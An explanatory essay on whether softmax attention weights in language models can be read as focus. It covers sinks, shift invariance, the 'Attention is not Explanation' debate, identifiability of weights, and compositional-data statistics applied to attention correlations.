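# Can attention weights and other sum-to-one quantities show what a model attends to?

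## How softmax turns scores into shares

An attention heat map is a grid of shaded squares that researchers draw from numbers inside a language model. Each row stands for a position in a text, and each column stands for a position the model can read from. A darker square means a larger attention weight. People who look at such a map mostly want to know which words the model was attending to when it produced a particular word, and the map appears to show this. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on designing models whose internals people can follow, describes an attention pattern as something that "can be plotted and read directly".

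The attention weights in each row normally add up to one because a function called softmax turns scores into shares of a fixed total. A token's weight can therefore fall because another weight rose, even if nothing about the token itself changed. Researchers disagree about how often this misleads people in practice. The model applies softmax inside every attention head and again at the end, where it turns scores for possible next words into probabilities.

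### From tokens to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can be a bit arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space but can split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Someone looking for the weight on "Ralph" may therefore have to check two columns.

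For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that every layer adds to. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers with 64 heads each for the larger model. That makes 2,304 sets of attention weights for every token, and a heat map of a single head shows one of them.

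*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the computation inside an attention head has changed little since. The head multiplies the running state at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query vector. It uses two more learned matrices to get a key vector and a value vector for each position it can read from. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Each result is an attention logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative.

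The division is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then their dot product over *d* entries has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. The queries and keys in each of their heads had 64 entries, so they divided by the square root of 64, which is 8.

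Softmax turns the logits into attention weights:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its weight. The exponential makes every logit positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. A model that generates text from left to right may attend only to the current and earlier positions, so the code sets the logits of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. All the weights of one head at one position form an attention row.

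The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by attention:

output = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Another learned matrix maps this average back to the size of the running state. The layer then sums the results from all its heads and adds the total to the running state, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The weights depend only on the queries and keys, not on the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this because where a head reads from and what it takes from there are then separate computations, so an analyst can study them one at a time.

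### Only differences between scores survive

Adding the same constant c to every logit in a row doesn't change the shares. Each exponential becomes exp(zᵢ + c) = exp(c) · exp(zᵢ), and the factor exp(c) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The logits (4, 2, 1), (104, 102, 101) and (0, −2, −3) therefore all give the same attention row.

The converse holds too, and *AutoTool* (2025), a paper about how language models choose software tools, includes a short proof. Suppose two sets of logits give identical shares. Then for every token the two exponentials stand in the same proportion, namely the proportion of the two denominators, and taking logarithms shows that the logits differ by one constant throughout. So a row of shares determines the logits up to a constant and no further. What it does determine is every difference between two logits, through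 an identity that *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) states in its appendix:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

Multiplying the logits can change the shares because it also multiplies the differences between the logits. Halving (4, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0.5) flattens the shares from (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) to (0.629, 0.231, 0.140).

Reading the raw logits instead of the shares has its own problem, because a logit of 4 need not mean the same thing in two different rows. Lee (2026) points out in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* that logits have a baseline that varies by position, since a long query vector inflates its dot products with keys in general, relevant or not. Elhage and colleagues likewise warn that these scores are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

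### A worked example

In this example, a row has three tokens. The first token of the text is called the "sink", and the other two are ordinary words, A and B. The logits are 4 for the sink, 2 for A and 1 for B. The sink's logit then rises to 5, while the other two stay the same.

| | Sink | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, before | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Exponential | 54.60 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 64.71 |
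| **Share, before** | **0.844** | **0.114** | **0.042** | **1** |
| Logit, after | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| Exponential | 148.41 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 158.52 |
| **Share, after** | **0.936** | **0.047** | **0.017** | **1** |

A's and B's shares both drop by 59 percent, although their scores stay the same, because the denominator grows. The ratio of A to B remains exp(2 − 1), or about 2.72, because it does not depend on the sink. On a heat map, the squares for A and B would fade, and a reader could easily conclude that both words had become less relevant.

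Softmax is shift invariant, so the logits (5, 2, 1) give the same shares as (4, 1, 0). Someone who sees only the two rows of shares therefore cannot tell whether the sink's score went up by one or the scores of A and B both went down by one. We know that A's score did not change only because the table also lists the logits.

Centering the logits doesn't solve this problem either, because each centered score still depends on the other tokens' logits. Lee subtracts the row's average from each logit, which removes the arbitrary constant and leaves scores that sum to zero, and calls the result a "zero-sum competition" among the tokens in view. In the example, A's centered score goes from −0.33 to −0.67 when only the sink's logit changes, while the difference between A's and B's scores stays at 1.

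Statisticians have a vocabulary for data of this kind, and it will be useful. A composition is a list of positive parts of a whole, which carries only relative information. Closure is the operation of dividing the parts by their sum so that they add up to one. Softmax is thus exponentiation followed by closure, and Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, build their analysis on the observation that an attention row is a composition in exactly this sense. (Closure also forces some correlations between the parts, whatever the data.)

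An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large attention share out of proportion to its meaning. High attention alone does not make a token a sink, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. The sink share, s, is the part of a row that falls on the sink, and the remaining tokens are the content tokens. The s of 0.844 in the example is ordinary; Papamichalis and Ruane report a mean of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

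### Models whose attention weights do not add up to one

In some recent models, a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the head give every token a weight near zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open models, describes the same method. It adds a term exp(b) to the denominator, where b is a sink logit learned for each head and not tied to any token.

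Let b be 4, and let A and B from the worked example be the only tokens, with logits 2 and 1 as before. Their weights are again 0.114 and 0.042, which now add up to 0.156. The remaining 0.844 goes to no token and adds no value vector to the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this construction equals an ordinary softmax over the real tokens multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. In this example, the ordinary softmax gives 0.731 and 0.269, and the gate is 0.156. The gate scales both weights equally, so their ranking and ratio stay the same.

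Shift invariance, though, no longer holds for the tokens alone. Adding 1 to the logits of both A and B while b stays at 4 more than doubles A's weight, to 0.245. The overall level of the token scores matters in these models because b is fixed, so the total weight in a row is informative, unlike in an ordinary attention row, where it is always 1. DeepSeek-V4's heat maps are also harder to interpret because many of its weights fall on compressed blocks, each of which merges several neighboring tokens, so a column may not correspond to any one word.

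### The same function at the output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the running state by a final matrix to get an output logit for every token in its vocabulary (201,088 tokens for gpt-oss). Softmax turns these logits into a probability for each possible next token.

The points above also apply to output probabilities. If three candidate words had output logits of 4, 2 and 1 and all others were negligible, their probabilities would be 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Raising the leading candidate's logit to 5 would cut the runner-up's probability from 11 percent to 5 percent, even though the runner-up's own logit had not changed. Output probabilities are the model's actual prediction, and software that generates text draws the next token from them. Attention weights, however, are intermediate quantities whose effect depends on the value vectors and all the layers that follow.

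### Three things "attends to" can mean

When someone reading a heat map says "the model attends to A", they could be making a claim about selection, contribution or effect, and some of these claims may be true while others are false.

Selection is the share that the head gives to A, which is 0.114 in the first row of the example. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call the attention weight a measure of "selection strength", and the heat map shows this directly, but only for one head. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may ignore a token because another head already attends to it and does the same job, so the model may rely heavily on a word even if its square is pale for this head. The weight also doesn't explain why the head selected what it did. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes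 this as the core remaining problem. Its example is a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the answers and all the interesting logic is in how it chooses which one.

A's contribution is what it adds to the head's output, which depends on its value vector as well as its weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) describe a token that has a large weight but hardly affects the result, because its vector is close to zero after the output matrix is applied. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.1 and those of A and B have length 5. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.08, and A adds one of length 0.57, about seven times as long, even though A's weight is about a seventh of the sink's. Direction also matters because, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone stress, vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so a token can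 offset what the other tokens add to the output.

A's effect is how the model's behavior changes when someone removes A. Measuring it requires an experiment, which can take more than one form. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights of a stretch of text to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace a token's value vector with zeros and leave the weights in that layer unchanged. For A, the choice of method makes little difference to the other weights, since rescaling only raises B's weight from 0.042 to 0.047. For the sink, the difference is very large. Zeroing the sink's value vector leaves A's weight at 0.114, while removing the sink's weight and rescaling raises A's to 0.731 and multiplies by 6.4 everything that the content tokens write.

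## The case for reading attention weights as focus

A good argument for taking a heat map at face value is that a head's output is a weighted average and the attention weights are its exact coefficients, so nobody has to estimate them. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) write in *What Does BERT Look At?* that attention is easy to interpret because a weight is how much one word counts when the head computes the next representation of another.

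The weights also take very little extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them. Measuring a token's effect by experiment means running the model again each time. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store all the weights, so an analyst has to recompute the relevant ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, timed a method that does this. It took less than half as long as one run of the model, while experiments of similar quality needed at least 32 runs.

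The best argument for reading attention weights as focus is that some heads have regular patterns that match functions people can name.

### What Clark and colleagues read off BERT

BERT is an early transformer from Google that reads a whole passage in both directions at once and learns by filling in masked words. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each at most 128 tokens long, through a version with 144 attention heads. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five others did the same for the next token.

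They then tested the heads on grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess, and checked the guesses against human annotations of Wall Street Journal sentences. They compared the heads with a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for each grammatical relation.

| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed distance (% correct) |
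|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first three rows are impressive, given that nobody taught BERT any grammar. But each figure comes from the best of 144 heads, and Clark and colleagues note that no single head captures sentence structure as a whole. They also trained a small classifier on word vectors and the attention weights from all the heads, and it found the right grammatical parent for 77 percent of words. A network given word vectors and distances but no attention weights reached 58 percent, and the classifier reached only 30 percent with weights from a mostly untrained BERT.

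The problem with shares of a fixed total barely affects the single-head results, because each guess depends only on which word has the largest weight, and softmax keeps the order of the logits. Clark and colleagues also skipped BERT's special marker tokens when they picked each guess, so even a marker with 90 percent of the row's weight could not change the result. The problem can still affect comparisons of whole rows, such as their clustering of heads by similarity.

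In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of each passage. The separator occurs twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give each occurrence less than one percent. This is a problem for reading attention weights as focus, because it would mean that BERT focuses mostly on end markers in these layers.

Clark and colleagues measured how much small changes in each attention weight affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onward, changing the weights on the separator token hardly affected it. They also found that heads with a specific job attend to the separator when that job doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. They suggested that this attention is a no-op, meaning that the head adds almost nothing to the running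 state, and Kobayashi and colleagues later supported this by measuring the lengths of the vectors involved. So in the best-known study of this kind, Clark and colleagues could not interpret the largest weights from the weights alone.

### A recent method that relies on weights

Researchers still use raw attention weights, sometimes with good results. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked for the heads that locate relevant passages in very long prompts. They used questions whose relevant passage they already knew. For each head, they added up the attention weights from each of the question's tokens to that passage, then averaged over those tokens.

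Zhang and colleagues needed only seventy examples to rank the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. When they switched off the top 32, about 3 percent of the total, the model almost completely failed to find a statement hidden in irrelevant text. Switching off 32 heads from an older ranking, which counts how often a head's largest weight falls on the token the model is copying, hurt its performance much less. Only 8 heads were in both sets of 32.

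On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, a search tool that used the attention weights of 16 top-ranked heads found 91.8 percent of the relevant passages in its top ten results. A similar method that uses every head found 85.3 percent, and the best conventional search tool in the comparison found 79.2 percent.

Switching off heads provides about the best evidence there is for raw weights, because the experiment does not depend on reading weights. It shows that the chosen heads matter for retrieval, but not that the passage with the most attention caused any particular answer. Zhang and colleagues also corrected for passages that attract attention whatever the question is, by subtracting the weight each passage received when they replaced the question with "N/A".

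Adding up raw shares has one advantage over comparing ratios. A head that puts 95 percent of a row on the first token has at most 5 percent left for all the passages together, so it adds little to the total. An analyst would want this if the head is idle at that position.

*DySCO* (2026), a paper on improving how models use long contexts, describes the same way of choosing heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps the older definition based on copying.

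### "Attention is not Explanation"

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known criticism of reading attention weights as focus. Its main models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks process a text word by word, here in both directions, and keep a hidden vector for each word. The model then averages these vectors using a single row of attention weights, and a final layer turns the average into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. Each prediction has only one row of weights, applied just before the final layer, which ought to make this a favorable setting for reading weights as focus.

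Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how fast the prediction changes with small changes to the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

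For film reviews, attention's average agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Across all datasets, its average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Gradients and leave-one-out mostly agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that recurrence causes the low agreement, since the hidden vector at "waste" may already contain information from the whole review.

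They also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled each row of weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had held a large weight. Then they searched for adversarial weights that were as far as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible. In one negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same.

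Changing the attention weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as hospital records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where a few informative words seemed to determine the classification.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced a trained network's attention weights, one text at a time, with numbers that no attention layer had produced. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single score, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also saw no reason why an explanation has to be unique, so attention might provide one of several.

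Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On the two news datasets, fixing every weight at the same value barely lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. It fell from 0.942 to 0.934 on one and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the other, so they dropped both datasets. One of them, which sorts hockey posts from baseball posts, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations. Some of the most striking evidence against reading attention weights as focus therefore came from a task where attention made almost no difference.

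Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Each of these adversaries had to use one set of parameters for a whole dataset. For film reviews, one of them matched the original F1 (0.906 against 0.902) with an average distance of 0.405 between the two models' attention rows, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So trainable alternatives exist, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, but for the same loss in accuracy they are less extreme than the alternatives found separately for each text.

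Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and measured how well the network did the task with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
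| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights were the most useful on three of the four datasets and practically tied on the fourth. The adversary's weights did better than equal ones on the two medical datasets but much worse on both sets of film reviews. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain information about which words matter for the task. This test can't show whether the recurrent network's own prediction depended on those words.

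The low correlations between attention and other importance measures are also weaker evidence against attention than they once seemed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later finding that many importance measures agree poorly with one another. Disagreement with another measure counts against attention only if that measure is close to the truth, and Jain and Wallace had warned against treating theirs as ground truth.

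Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned. A head that tracks direct objects is evidence of what it learned, even if the model doesn't use that head for every prediction.

### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 experiments don't transfer directly to transformers. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of attention rows for each token, and the running state carries information past all of them. Shuffling one row would probably change little, but mostly because there are so many heads, so the result would be weak evidence about what a weight means.

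Jain and Wallace also mostly reported results for additive attention, which scores words with a small neural network, rather than for the dot-product attention that transformers use, though the two gave similar results. But Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each hidden vector carries about the model's answer and found that additive weights tracked this better than dot-product weights did. Their models, however, were small text classifiers and question-answering networks with a single attention layer.

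A column labeled "waste" in a middle layer of a heat map stands for a vector that already combines several words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found strong mixing in BERT. A token's own share of its vector shrinks from layer to layer, but it usually remains the largest single part. The labels on a heat map are therefore reasonable, but they become less exact in deeper layers.

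In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to test whether attention causally affects the behavior of small models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. At the largest setting, this raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 percent, but it had no clear effect on the behavior of GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. It seemed to harm Llama-3.2-3B slightly, and the gains and losses on OPT-1.3B roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

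The experiment is a weak basis for that conclusion. It used only two random seeds for each Llama model, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The rise is also oddly small. Adding the constant, 2, multiplies a token's exponential by about 7.4, so tokens that start with small shares should have gained far more than 24 percent.

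### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved, without needing an adversary, that knowing a transformer head's output and value vectors is not enough to work out its attention weights when the text is long.

The proof works by counting equations. A row over *n* tokens has *n* unknown weights. If the value vectors have *d* entries, the head's output gives at most *d* independent equations for those weights. When *n* is larger than *d*, the weights can move in at least *n* − *d* independent directions without changing the output.

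The weights must also sum to one, which removes one direction in which they could change without changing the output. Suppose each value vector is a single number (*d* = 1) and two tokens have the values 1 and 2. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.6) both give an output of 1.5, but the second pair sums to 0.9, so only the first is allowed. If a third token has the value 3, the constraint no longer determines the weights. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both sum to one and give an output of 2, but the middle token would be the darkest square in a heat map of the first set and the palest in a heat map of the second.

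In general, a row of *n* tokens whose value vectors have *d* entries leaves at least *n* − *d* − 1 free directions, so alternative weights exist once *n* is at least *d* + 2. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. There is less room to move when many weights are close to zero, as in a row that a sink dominates. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. With value vectors of 128 entries, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would leave at least 9,871.

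Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row that cancels out in the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention is identical to the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlates less with them as texts get longer. The peak on the separator in the middle layers disappears, which fits the idea that attention to the separator is a no-op. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one, so its values are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the weights a probability distribution and still ties each output to a single row.

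The proof has limited scope because the ambiguity arises only when someone reasons backward from the output. The query and the keys determine exactly one row of weights. The head also could not have produced most of the alternative rows that give the same output. With the keys fixed, the logits depend only on the query, which in BERT has 64 entries. The head can therefore reach at most a 64-dimensional family of rows, while all possible rows over 128 tokens form a 127-dimensional space. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model produced applies here too.

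### What the position can still claim

The weights are still an exact record of selection because they are the coefficients the head used, even if other coefficients would have produced the same result. The dispute is over whether a large weight on a token also shows that the token contributed much to the output, or that the answer would have been different without it.

Even stable attention patterns can be only weakly related to what influences a model's output. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some attention heads consistently concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model made a plan or reconsidered. The paper also measured each sentence's effect directly, by having the model continue many times with and without it. Sentences that got more attention from these heads tended to have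 larger effects on what followed, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention weights to predict the effect of removing text from the prompt of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Averaging the weights over all heads gave poor predictions. They then learned one coefficient for each head, so that some heads counted more than others. The weighted sum did much better, predicting the effects about as well as a method that runs many removal experiments on every new text. So attention weights do contain information about effect, but learning the coefficients took roughly 64,000 runs of the model with pieces of text removed.

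## What a fixed total does to correlations and comparisons

When Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads on grammar, they used only the position of the largest weight in each row, which softmax preserves. Many other calculations use the sizes of the weights, such as averaging a token's share over many positions, correlating the shares of two tokens, or comparing rows from prompts of different lengths. Statisticians have objected to calculations like these for more than a century, mostly in fields where the shares are minerals in a rock or species in a sample.

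### Pearson's ratios

Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity produces ratios that are correlated. Suppose x, y and z vary independently. When z is large, x/z and y/z both tend to be small, and when z is small, both tend to be large, so the two ratios rise and fall together.

Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives an approximate formula for the size of this correlation:

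r ≈ v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of x, y and z. The formula works when these are small, because the percentage change in x/z is then roughly the percentage change in x minus the percentage change in z, and likewise for y/z. The changes in x and y are independent and contribute nothing to the covariance, but both ratios contain the same change in z, which contributes v₃².

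If all three quantities have the same coefficient of variation, v, the formula gives v² / 2v², or 0.5. Yule's example uses measurements of three bones. If someone grouped the measurements in threes at random, so that the bones in a group came from different skeletons, and divided two of the measurements by the third, the two ratios would still have a correlation probably close to 0.5. An exercise in the same textbook uses Pearson's figures for skulls, whose breadth, height and length have coefficients of variation of 3.89, 3.50 and 3.24 percent. The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length, even for measurements combined at random.

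Attention weights also share a denominator, the sum of all the exponentials in the row. Unlike Pearson's z, this sum includes the exponentials of the two tokens being compared, which pushes the correlation between their weights down instead of up.

### Shares that must add up to one

If one share in a row rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. Lundborg (2024), in *Perturbation-based Analysis of Compositional Data*, writes this as an identity for a composition with D parts:

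Cov(p₁, p₂) + Cov(p₁, p₃) + … + Cov(p₁, p_D) = −Var(p₁)

The covariances of p₁ with every part, including itself, add up to its covariance with the total. The total is always 1, so this covariance is zero. The covariance of p₁ with itself is Var(p₁), so its covariances with the other parts must add up to −Var(p₁). Any part that varies must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other part, whatever the data.

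The strength of this effect depends on the number of parts, D. If all parts have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance, each part's D − 1 covariances with the others add up to minus its variance. Each pair therefore has a correlation of −1/(D − 1), which is −0.5 for three parts.

The geologist Felix Chayes made this negative bias his main criticism of how colleagues correlated the components of rocks. John Aitchison, the statistician who developed the standard methods for compositions in the 1980s, recounts this criticism in *Compositional Data Analysis* and complains that most people ignored such warnings. If the components were exchangeable, the bias would be −0.11 for an igneous rock with about ten main components, but only −0.001 for an attention row with a thousand tokens, so one could reasonably think that the problem disappears in long prompts.

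The fixed total matters more when one part is much larger than the rest. Lundborg notes that the covariances between an outside variable and all the shares must sum to zero. Suppose a head puts less weight on the sink when a question is harder. The content tokens' shares, taken together, must then rise with difficulty, even if their logits don't change. An analyst who looked only at the content tokens could conclude that the head reads harder questions more closely, when only the sink's logit changed.

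### How a varying sink makes content tokens correlate

To see how the sink affects correlations, we can split each content token's weight into two factors. Let u = 1 − s be the part of the row that does not go to the sink, and let cᵢ be token i's share of that part. The token's weight is then pᵢ = u · cᵢ. In the worked example from the first section, u was 0.156 and A's share of it was 0.731, so A's weight was 0.114.

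Now suppose that u varies from row to row independently of the content shares. Writing E for an average over rows, the covariance between two content tokens' weights is

Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) = E[u²] · E[cᵢcⱼ] − E[u]² · E[cᵢ] · E[cⱼ]

Since E[u²] equals Var(u) + E[u]², this becomes

Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) = Var(u) · E[cᵢcⱼ] + E[u]² · Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The second term reflects how the head divides its attention among the content tokens. The first term comes from the sink and is positive whenever the sink share varies, because the content shares are positive. It pushes every pair of content tokens toward a positive correlation, much like Pearson's result, with u as the common factor.

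A small example shows how large the first term can get. A head attends to a sink and two content tokens, A and B. The sink's share is either 0.72 or 0.96, with a mean of 0.84. A gets either 60 or 40 percent of the remainder, and B gets the rest. The four combinations are equally common.

| Sink | A | B | A after dropping the sink | B after dropping the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
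| 0.72 | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.96 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Here Var(u) is 0.0144, E[u]² is 0.0256, the average of c_A · c_B is 0.24, and the covariance of c_A and c_B is −0.01. The sink's term is therefore 0.003456 and the other term is −0.000256, so the weights of A and B have a covariance of 0.0032. Each weight has a variance of 0.004, so their correlation is +0.8. If the analyst drops the sink and rescales the two weights to sum to one, the correlation is exactly −1.

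The identity for covariances still holds, because the sink absorbs the negative part. A's correlation with the sink is −0.95.

Neither number is a good guide to how the head treats A and B. The +0.8 correctly describes the weights, since A and B both get more in rows where the sink gets less, but it doesn't show that the head selects A and B together. Greenacre points out in *Measuring Subcompositional Incoherence* that two shares that add up to one always have a correlation of −1, whatever the data, so the −1 isn't evidence that A and B compete. With more content tokens, the correlation after rescaling is no longer fixed, but closure still biases it.

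A fairly small swing in the sink share can change the sign of the correlation between A and B. In the example, the correlation would be zero if the sink share alternated between about 0.807 and 0.873, and positive if it swung more widely. A change of three percentage points either way is small relative to 0.84, but it is about 20 percent of the 0.16 that the content tokens divide between them.

The effect persists in long rows. Suppose a row has a thousand exchangeable content tokens, and each one's share of the content has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the sink share is fixed, any two tokens' weights have a correlation of −0.001. If the sink share has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the correlation is about +0.17. Adding tokens shrinks the bias from closure but not the sink's effect, because u multiplies every content share.

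The formula assumes that u is independent of how the head divides the rest, which may often be false. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's specialized heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply, so the separator's share probably falls when a relevant word is present. In that case the covariance has further terms, which could make it larger or smaller. Part of a positive correlation between content tokens could then reflect the head's function, but we can't tell how much from the shares alone.

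### Removing one part changes the others' correlations

The jump from +0.8 to −1 is an extreme case of subcompositional incoherence. A subcomposition is what remains when some parts are dropped and the rest are rescaled to sum to one. Correlations between shares violate Aitchison's principle of subcompositional coherence, which is that two scientists, one with the full composition and one with only a subcomposition, should reach the same conclusions about the parts they have in common.

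Greenacre and Primicerio (2013), in *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis*, illustrate the problem with six samples made up of four fatty acids. They calculated the correlations twice, once with all four acids and once after removing the one labeled 18:00 and rescaling the other three.

| Pair of fatty acids | Correlation with 18:00 included | Correlation with 18:00 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16:1(n-7) and 18:4(n-3) | −0.671 | −0.952 |
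| 20:5(n-3) and 18:4(n-3) | +0.357 | −0.139 |
| 16:1(n-7) and 20:5(n-3) | −0.038 | −0.171 |

From the same six samples, one researcher would report that 20:5(n-3) and 18:4(n-3) tend to occur together, and another would report a weak tendency in the opposite direction, because only one of them includes a third acid. That acid's share ranges from 2.5 percent in one sample to 51.5 percent in another, so removing it rescales the remaining shares far more in some samples than in others. The sink has the same role in an attention row.

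The ratios between the remaining acids do not change. In the first sample, the removal raises the share of 16:1(n-7) from 0.343 to 0.559 and the share of 20:5(n-3) from 0.217 to 0.353, but their ratio stays at 1.58. This is why Aitchison recommended working with log-ratios.

### Is approximate coherence enough?

Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022) argue in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* that a method does not have to satisfy Aitchison's principle exactly, and that being close to coherent is enough for practical purposes. Greenacre had already argued this in the paper on measuring incoherence, partly because log-ratios have their own problems, such as how to handle zeros. The measure proposed there compares the distances between components in the full composition with the distances after dropping some parts and rescaling. It is zero if they match.

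Greenacre tested this on 11 chemical components of 47 Roman glass cups, using a distance that is not exactly coherent. The discrepancy was only 0.2 percent when the five components kept included some of the most abundant ones, but 6.6 percent when they were five of the rarest. The difference makes sense because rescaling hardly changes the shares when the dropped parts were small.

This comparison is not very reassuring for attention rows, because dropping a sink with a share of 0.84 leaves only the small parts. Dropping a few commas from a row without a sink is much less of a concern.

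Correlation also did badly on Greenacre's measure of incoherence. One version of the measure gives abundant components more influence and tests every pair of components after rescaling the pair to a fixed total. In that version, the distance used for the glass cups had an incoherence of less than 1 percent, while distances between standardized shares, which depend only on correlations, had an incoherence of 34 percent. Rescaled pairs are the hardest test, since they always have a correlation of −1, but the gap is still large. So the argument for tolerating a little incoherence gives little support to using correlations between raw attention weights.

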